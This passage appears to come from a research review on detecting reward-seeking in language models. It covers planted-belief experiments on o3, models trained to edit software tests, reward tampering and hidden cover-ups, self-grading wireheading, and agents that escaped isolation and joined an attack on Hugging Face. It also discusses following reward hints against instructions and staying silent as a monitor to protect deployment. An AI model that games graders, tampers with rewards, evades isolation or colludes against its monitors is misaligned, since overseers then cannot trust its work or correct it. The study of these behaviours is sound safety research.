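They compared four authorities: the grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which they expected to matter least. These form six pairs. With three styles and two directions, that made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Every copy wrote code in 14 sets of tasks, ten of which involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a safety monitor. The researchers measured only the style of the code, not how the models resolved the dilemmas.

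Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed less.

| Pair of authorities | Probability that the first one's advantage grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
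| Leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

These probabilities concern only the direction of the change, so a small shift between users and EU law can still reach 0.980. They account only for chance variation in each copy's answers, not for differences that might appear if the fine-tuning or the original training run were repeated.

The increase varied by task. In short Python exercises and the promise task, it was almost certain for all three pairs that included the grader. In a set of ethical dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank (the probability that it grew was 0.171). Results for longer programming exercises were inconclusive.

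### What else could have grown

Højmark and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for the trend. The late checkpoint reasons at greater length, but the grader's advantage was still larger at that checkpoint when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. The trend also remained when they used percentages instead of log-odds. Finally, they checked whether the late checkpoint found the documents about graders more believable than the others. When asked to rate the documents' realism out of 20, it gave slightly lower ratings than the early checkpoint for all four authorities.

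Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation. Every checkpoint could identify the grader's preference when the researchers asked directly, but the late checkpoint mentioned the planted beliefs more often while writing code. Among the longest reasoning traces in the ten dilemma sets, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. In some sets, the late checkpoint also matched preferences to authorities more accurately.

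The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which a model had correctly recalled an authority's preference and had not mixed any up. The grader's advantage still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. This is reassuring, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers in each dilemma set, and none in several sets.

A deeper problem is that, even with the filter, a model may not have considered both preferences. When the models mentioned any authority's preference while programming, it was almost always the grader's, so a late checkpoint that writes single quotation marks may have remembered what the grader wants without considering the leadership. It would still be acting on a belief about its grader, which fits the definition of reward-seeking, but it would not have chosen the grader over the leadership as the copy in the promise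 transcript did. To separate the two cases, the researchers could state both preferences in every document, so that a model that recalls one would tend to recall the other, and then analyse only the answers that mention both.

Another possibility is that a better programmer thinks more about code quality, and that code quality is closely related to the idea of a grader. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to coding, but they have not yet done so. They point out that the trend also appears in many of the dilemma sets, although those tasks require code too.

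### Models trained to please a known authority

Researchers can't check the method's answers on o3 because nobody knows in advance whom an o3 checkpoint serves. So Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to serve that authority, kept the attempts in which it did so, and rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. They then trained the version on the edited attempts.

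In the short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over users when the style was comprehensions. The grader and leadership versions also gave the expected results in three other sets of tasks.

The version trained to please users did not, and in those three sets it leaned slightly towards the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues think the training was at fault. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and earlier versions trained to please users tended to put OpenAI's policies above users' requests. This version was also the least consistent when asked directly whom it served. It named users in 82% of answers, while the grader and leadership versions named their own authority in 99% and 94%. Compared with the original model,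 it had moved towards users in all four sets.

This explanation is plausible, but the failure limits what we can conclude from the measure. Someone who tested the user version without knowing its history would have concluded from most of the tasks that it served the grader. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in a single version, and the main o3 finding is such a change.

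Fine-tuning on the documents also weakened the preferences that the method was supposed to detect. Before fine-tuning, the three versions chose their own authority's option in 67% to 72% of a separate set of tasks. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%, although they still clearly favoured their own authority. A small gap could therefore mean that fine-tuning had weakened a preference that the original model had.

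Some versions also had trouble recalling what other authorities wanted. After training on one pair of beliefs, the leadership version almost always recalled the leadership's preference but gave the EU's correctly only 27% of the time. In a repeat of the test, it recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers about EU law but then gave the leadership's. When the researchers trained it on the EU documents alone, it answered correctly every time.

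Højmark and colleagues conclude that the version had learned the EU's preference but was inclined to answer with the leadership's. The 18% supports this. But a third of the answers confused who wanted what, and success with the EU documents alone doesn't show how well the model learned the same fact from a mixed set. If the model learned one side of the conflict less firmly, the other side has an advantage unrelated to motive.

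### Models trained to cheat on tests

Two other models were a harder test of the method because Højmark and colleagues had not trained them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the software tests, and both models learned to edit the tests.

| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before this training | After |
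|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

(These figures are for comprehensions in short Python exercises, averaged over the three opposing authorities.)

A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to switch to comprehensions after learning that a grader likes them, and the documents never mention editing test files. The larger gap therefore suggests that the training taught something more general about satisfying graders. Redwood had also formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference between the two models.

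In one check, Højmark and colleagues asked the gpt-oss-120b hacker which style users preferred. In 23 of 96 cases, it gave no usable answer and instead tried to look up the answer in places such as a code repository or the web, although it had access to neither.

The comparison can't show that learning to cheat caused the increase. Each hacker had received extra reinforcement learning on tasks marked by software tests, and the original model had not. Perhaps any such training makes a model more sensitive to graders, even if it never cheats. A third version, trained for as long on tests it could not edit, would test this. If its gap also rose to around 86 points, learning to cheat would have added little to the increase.

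### Whether the method will keep working

The measure depends on models not realising that someone has planted the beliefs. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers for signs of suspicion and found one case, in which a reward hacker wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The scan could only detect doubts that a model put into words.

A reader of the announcement asked whether the method works only because no developer yet uses it in training. If developers rewarded models for a small gap, the models might learn to distrust such documents or to hide their preferences. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models will notice that their beliefs have changed.

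Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method shows no gap in a new model, the model could lack reward-seeking, or the recipe could be wrong for that model. No independent team appears to have published a replication by early October 2026, but they have released their documents, which should make replication easier.

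### Models without safety training

The o3 checkpoints came from a run that trained only for capability, with no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise. The lack of safety training also makes the result harder to interpret as override. A checkpoint that nobody had trained to be honest may have had little motivation to keep promises, in which case there was little for the grader's approval to override.

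Safety training might remove reward-seeking or just make it less visible. One participant in the online discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* cites figures for metagaming in more recent use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The participant thinks these figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Metagaming also differs from reward-seeking, since a model can think about a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without stating it.

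A better test would apply the two opposed sets of documents to the same checkpoint before and after safety training. If the gap in coding style stayed the same while the model stopped breaking promises, the safety training would have taught it to be honest in that situation without making it less attentive to graders.

### Which motive produces the gap

Højmark and colleagues' definition covers instrumental and terminal pursuit alike, so the gap doesn't reveal which of them produced it.

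New documents could show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified, much as devaluing a later outcome would. One set would state that developers use scores on these tasks to decide how to modify the model, and the other that developers record the scores but never use them. If the grader's advantage disappeared after the second set, the model probably wanted approval in order to avoid modification.

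Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that are close to reward-seeking. A model might want its training to strengthen each action it takes, or it might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. The second motive could make the test's result misleading. If the model believed that the leadership decides which models to deploy, it would write code to please the leadership. The gap would then favour the leadership, and a model that only wanted to be deployed would look loyal to its developers.

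## Tampering, stated reasoning and internal states as evidence of motive

Training opposite beliefs into two copies of a model takes a lot of work, so people usually judge a model's motives from evidence that is easier to collect. They may catch it altering its own score, see it mention reward in its written reasoning, or find activity inside the network that seems to represent a grader. A habit or an ordinary wish to finish the task can often produce the same evidence, so none of it is direct proof that the model wants reward.

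### Altering the score

*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that computes or records the reward. The parcel sorter is tampering if it edits the score log, whereas it is hacking its reward if it crushes parcels because the barcode reader still gives it a full score. Tampering looks like strong evidence of pursuit because editing the log doesn't improve how the parcels are handled.

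Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward without being trained to. Researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. An early task rewarded echoing a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model a version of its own code that it could edit to get a much higher reward. They told it that it was in training and let it plan in a scratchpad presented as private.

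The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change in seven of them. A comparison model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to do so in 100,000 trials. When an event never happens in $n$ trials, its true rate is probably below $3/n$, which here is 3 in 100,000. The training in cheating therefore seems to have made tampering at least 45 times as common.

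Nobody had rewarded the model for changing its reward, so the tampering was not a habit learned that way. But the model had learned to make records look better than the work behind them, and it could treat a reward function as another such record. This tendency could lead to tampering even if the model had no interest in reward. The seven cover-ups are weak evidence of a plan to avoid consequences, because the earlier tasks had already rewarded hiding things.

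The model left its reward alone in more than 99.8% of trials. This is also evidence against override, although the model may have overlooked the opportunity to tamper in many of those trials. When Anthropic trained the model not to flatter users, tampering fell substantially but didn't disappear. This suggests that flattery and tampering partly shared a cause, possibly a general willingness to cheat.

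### Models that grade their own work

Tampering becomes much more common when a model can set its own reward while training continues. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied a simple case in which a model writes an answer and then grades it. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward. The term comes from experiments in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of the brain.

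Their mathematical argument assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average, and that the agent can always take an action that sets its reward to 1. An agent that always takes this action has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does honest work once and then goes back to full marks, its return is at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is

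$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

Setting the reward is therefore always better for an agent that maximises it, however much the agent discounts the future.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, simple arithmetic and summarising news articles. They compared three conditions:

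| Condition | The model grades itself | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external check |
| Honest | Yes | An external check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The effect was largest for summarising. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed at around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

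The models were overconfident about their summaries even in the Honest condition, where their grades didn't count. Their average grade exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 in that condition and 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, so giving them control of the reward added about 0.37. Part of that increase probably came from worse summaries rather than higher grades, because training reinforced each summary together with the grade that followed it. A bad summary with a high grade got as much reinforcement as a good summary with the same grade.

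The experiment shows that control over the reward can cause grade inflation, but it doesn't show that the models wanted reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, so an update could strengthen the tendency to give full marks without the model ever representing reward, as with the two-action policy.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could freeze the weights of a self-grading model and tell it that low grades now earn more reward. A model that pursued reward and believed the message would start giving itself low grades, while one acting from habit would keep giving itself full marks. The experimenter would need to check that the model doesn't interpret the message as an instruction to give itself low grades.

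Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered about 75% of the problems correctly. Grade inflation of this kind is not evidence of override, because the model could get high grades and still do good work.

### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

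Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they could not pass honestly. They also believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented this check.

A habit reinforced by the real scorer would not easily explain why the agents put so much effort into getting around a check that didn't exist. They seem to have acted on a belief about their grader, which fits pursuit of a passing mark. But an agent may also want to finish its assignment and consider it finished when the scorer passes it. That agent would be just as interested in the scorer, but it would have no use for a pass on a task nobody had given it.

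Some agents also took part in experiments that could have stopped them from passing but would produce information for the group. This is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own score. It makes more sense if the agent thought its attempt was already spoiled, as some did, or expected the others to share what they learned.

Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and over a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, so they had to leave much of the work to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motive also depends partly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which is hard to interpret.

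### What a model may mean by "reward"

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work towards an answer. Suppose the parcel sorter writes, "To get higher reward, I should use chute 4." It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing the job well, as a student might say she needs to show her working to get full marks. It may be repeating a stock phrase, since its training text contained many discussions of agents and rewards. Or it may want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

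The engineer can test some of these readings by making the reward and the job call for different chutes. She tells the sorter that parcels for Leeds still belong in chute 4, but that today the grader will give its point for chute 7. If "reward" only meant doing the job well, the sorter should keep using chute 4. If the phrase was a verbal habit, it may keep appearing, but it shouldn't affect the choice of chute. A sorter that pursues the point, for whatever reason, should switch to chute 7.

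A chain of thought that never mentions reward doesn't rule out pursuit of it. Redwood Research points out that a model need not work out how to maximise its score before every action. Training can store the results of such reasoning, so that the model behaves as if it had done the reasoning each time.

### How reasoning about graders grew in o3

Metagaming, a model's reasoning about how someone might be testing or overseeing it, complicated the experiments in which a prompt stated the grader's preference. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming directly in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. They followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training.

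In tests of whether it would misbehave, the model recognised that it was being tested for this in 20.6% of answers, up from 2%. The share stayed at zero in engineering tests. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased in both kinds of test, so the change went beyond recognising safety tests.

Two results suggest that this was more than a verbal habit. In a quiz where the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training. They found no such increase when a low score would block deployment instead, though a stock phrase would probably have spread to both versions. The model also searched its working environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. As in the warehouse, searching suggests pursuit, but the model may only have been trying to find out what counts as a correct answer.

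In a test where the model could falsify a log to hide bad readings, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

The model's vocabulary made the trend hard to measure. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for graders or overseers outside the task's scenario. It also used the name "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. A search for "grader" would have missed much of this, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to find the other terms.

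While deciding what to tell a fictional safety board, the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Taken literally, this describes a model that wants a high score now and doesn't care what happens afterwards. But the same model used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and in other transcripts it switched repeatedly between theories about what was going on.

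The model didn't always behave worse when it reasoned more about graders. In the task with the safety board, it considered more and more theories about what would earn reward, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of a generally malicious character. They ran some of the tests from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to cheat in training can lead to wider misbehaviour, and saw no misaligned answers or reasoning.

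Safety training had very different effects in different tests:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| A log that the model can falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In a third test, in which the model faced an impossible programming task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

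The model's apparent improvement in the log test may have come from learning to behave well for good reasons, or the model may have just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened. The quiz result shows that safety training can leave a model reasoning about its grader more than before.

### An instruction against a hint

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, from the same line of research, describes a task with almost no story that the model could recognize as fake. The prompt contained a direct instruction and a hint that giving an odd number would earn reward, and following the hint meant disobeying the instruction. The researchers compared early and late checkpoints of o3 with the released version.

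The late checkpoint followed the hint more than the early one or the released o3, even when the researchers reworded the instructions. The model also responded to the hint's meaning. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not those labelled as something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". By the end of capability training, it even decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being extremely hard to reason in.

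The model may have thought that anyone who put such an obvious hint in a prompt wanted it used, so the researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. This is a small case of override, in which the model followed a hint about reward instead of an explicit instruction, although disobeying had no serious consequences.

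Threats of inspection did not completely stop it either. The model responded somewhat to the stated chance of a check, but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. When the prompt stated that a person would read the reasoning behind every violation, the model sometimes treated this as a bluff.

A model that thinks a threat is a bluff has not knowingly accepted a risk to get reward, so these results give little evidence of how much risk it would accept. The researchers could instead run many rounds in one conversation, with an inspector who visibly catches violations and takes away points from later rounds. If the model kept following the hint after several penalties, it would be harder to argue that it didn't believe the warning.

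### Looking for the grader inside the model

Researchers can look in a model's activations for thoughts about graders that the model doesn't write down. One common tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. Researchers might train a probe to tell passages about being graded from other passages, then apply it to episodes in which the model doesn't mention grading.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests done before the model's release, describes the model's tendency to reason about how its outputs will be graded. Anthropic considered this a trend worth watching, although it seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. The model's activations indicated awareness of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

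A figure of this size depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a detector catches 90% of the episodes in which the model thinks about its grader and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the model were thinking about its grader in 3% of episodes, the detector would flag about 4.6% of all episodes, and about two in five of those flags would be mistakes. A low percentage from any such detector therefore needs a check against cases where researchers know the answer.

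Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights but have different safeguards, reports that the models reasoned about grading at significant rates and did not always put this reasoning into words. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. According to a summary of the card by Digital Applied (2026), in programming environments where cheating the grader was a particular risk, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. The summary describes 6% as actively exploitative. Because the 24% covers only those environments, comparing it with the 5% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that grader awareness rose nearly fivefold between models.

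Even a perfect detector would show only that the model represents its grader. A student in an exam knows that someone will mark her paper but may still care mainly about the subject. Researchers have to change the representation to find out whether it affects behaviour.

When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from grader awareness during programming tasks, the model's style of communication changed. Digital Applied reports that the steering affected presentation, such as hedging and conspicuous displays of openness, but not the code. So the model's internal representation of the grader was affecting what it wrote, which a probe alone could not have shown.

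The result fits a model that has learned which phrases graders like, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them to get a higher score. Steering can also change a model's style just by disturbing its activations, so this experiment, like the relief buttons, needs a control that steers in a random direction and disturbs the model equally.

If steering a model away from grader awareness lowered the reward it earned in training, this would show that its representation of the grader helped it earn reward. But a model that used the grader only as information, without pursuing reward, would also earn less. To show pursuit, researchers would need to find that the representation influences the model's choices between earning reward and doing what the developers asked.

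### Why two kinds of pursuit look alike

Suppose these tests convinced everyone that a model pursues its score. They would still have to find out whether it wants the score for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as staying in use long enough to reach a goal of its own. While its developers are watching, both motives usually recommend the same action:

| Option | Reward now | Chance that developers deploy the model |
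|---|---|---|
| Do the task well | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do the task badly | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Openly take over the score | 1.0 | 0.1 |

(These figures are invented.)

If the model can only do the task well or badly, it does the task well with either motive. Developers tend to keep models that score highly, so a higher score also raises the chance of deployment. The motives lead to different actions only if the model can also take control of the score. A terminal seeker would do that for the extra 0.1 in score, while an instrumental seeker would do the task well to protect its chance of deployment.

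Redwood Research draws a similar contrast in what it calls *honest tests*. Developers give the model control over its weights and training process inside an isolated environment, and truthfully tell it what they are doing. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it understands that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A model that needs to be deployed has a reason to leave the reward alone, but so does a model that doesn't care about the score. Leaving the reward alone is therefore much less informative about the model's motive than maximizing it.

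One argument for expecting terminal seekers is that an instrumental seeker needs extra reasoning, such as "seek reward only as long as this serves my long-term goal". If reward always serves that goal during training, the model never uses the part of this reasoning that would make it stop. Redwood Research suggests that the unused reasoning may gradually disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens, and the same process could leave a model that wants to be deployed for its own sake.

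### Choices that separate fitness-seekers

Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seekers* for models that want reward or something closely connected with being selected by training. It distinguishes three main types. The first wants high reward on the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). The second wants high return on the current action, meaning the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. The third wants influence in deployment, so it tries to be the model used there.

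Developers often train language models with a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return on every action equals that reward, so a model that pursues reward on the episode behaves just like one that pursues return on the action. A different reward scheme can distinguish them. Suppose the usual action leads to a final reward of 10. An alternative lowers the final reward to 9 but earns an overseer's approval, which adds 2 points to the return on that action and doesn't count towards the final reward. A model that pursues the episode's reward chooses the usual action, because 10 is more than 9, while one that pursues return on the action chooses the alternative, because its return is 11 rather than 10.

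A choice between reward and deployment can pick out the third type:

| What the model wants | Approval for this action, but a lower final reward | Full reward now, but no deployment | Low reward now, but certain deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Declines | Accepts | Declines |
| Return on the action | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |
| Influence in deployment | Depends on which option helps it get deployed | Declines | Accepts |

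An AI that wants to be deployed for the sake of some long-term goal would make the same choices between reward and deployment as one that wants deployment for its own sake. The two could disagree if developers offered to deploy a different model that would serve the long-term goal better, because only the AI with that goal would have a reason to step aside.

Among the less central possibilities Redwood Research lists is a model that wants to score higher than other attempts at the same task. When developers subtract a group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, four successful attempts with a reward of 1 each count as 0. If one attempt could make the other three fail, its result would count as $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. A model with this motive would hinder its rivals. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their findings instead, so this motive explains their behavior poorly.

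A model might also still think of itself as a helpful assistant but have come to believe that users want whatever earns reward. If an experimenter convinces it that the user wants something else, it should follow the user. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes followed the hint after the researchers had said they didn't want it to. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive because the model often doubted what it read.

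Real models may also have a mixture of these motives, which can show up only in some situations. Redwood Research distinguishes fitness-seekers that always act as if they might be in training from those that stop doing so when they think they are not. The first kind keeps seeking reward even if an experimenter announces that nobody is grading. Continued effort after the announcement could therefore come from habit, from care about the task, or from a reward-seeker that always allows for a hidden grader.

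### When the model doubts the offer

The choices in the table distinguish between motives only if the model believes what the experimenter tells it. Suppose the model expects a reward of 0.9 for doing the task well and is offered a reward of 1 for taking over its score. If it thinks the offer is real with probability $q$ and expects nothing otherwise, its expected reward from the offer is $q$. At $q = 0.8$, even a terminal reward-seeker does the task well, and an observer could mistake it for a model that wants to be deployed or one that cares about the work. Redwood Research adds that training against honest tests could teach a model not to believe them.

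An instrumental seeker can also accept an offer that looks like a trap. One participant in the online discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argued that only a model close to wanting reward on the episode would follow such an obvious hint, because a model with plans for deployment would not reveal itself for so little gain. Another, who had studied o3's reasoning, replied that minor cheating rarely leads developers to delay or heavily retrain a model. If the chance of deployment stays at 0.9 whether or not the model cheats, cheating doesn't endanger a long-term plan.

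The second participant said of the late o3 checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". The model often reasoned through several layers of what its developers might want it to think they wanted, and nearly any motive could fit that reasoning. The objection seems right about o3, since nobody has shown that it believed the threats or offers in these tests. It would be weaker for a model that had repeatedly seen its developers keep their word.

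Developers already use models to monitor other models, so a monitoring task can test a model's motive without requiring it to trust an unusual offer. Developers could ask a model to check the work of another copy of itself, after planting a clear case of misconduct in that work. A model that wants reward on its own episode should report the misconduct, because accurate reports earn reward and it doesn't care what happens to the other copy. A model that wants influence in deployment might stay silent if it thought the report would lead developers to withdraw both copies. But it would also have to believe that the developers wouldn't find the misconduct anyway, so the experimenter would need to measure that belief before drawing conclusions from its silence.
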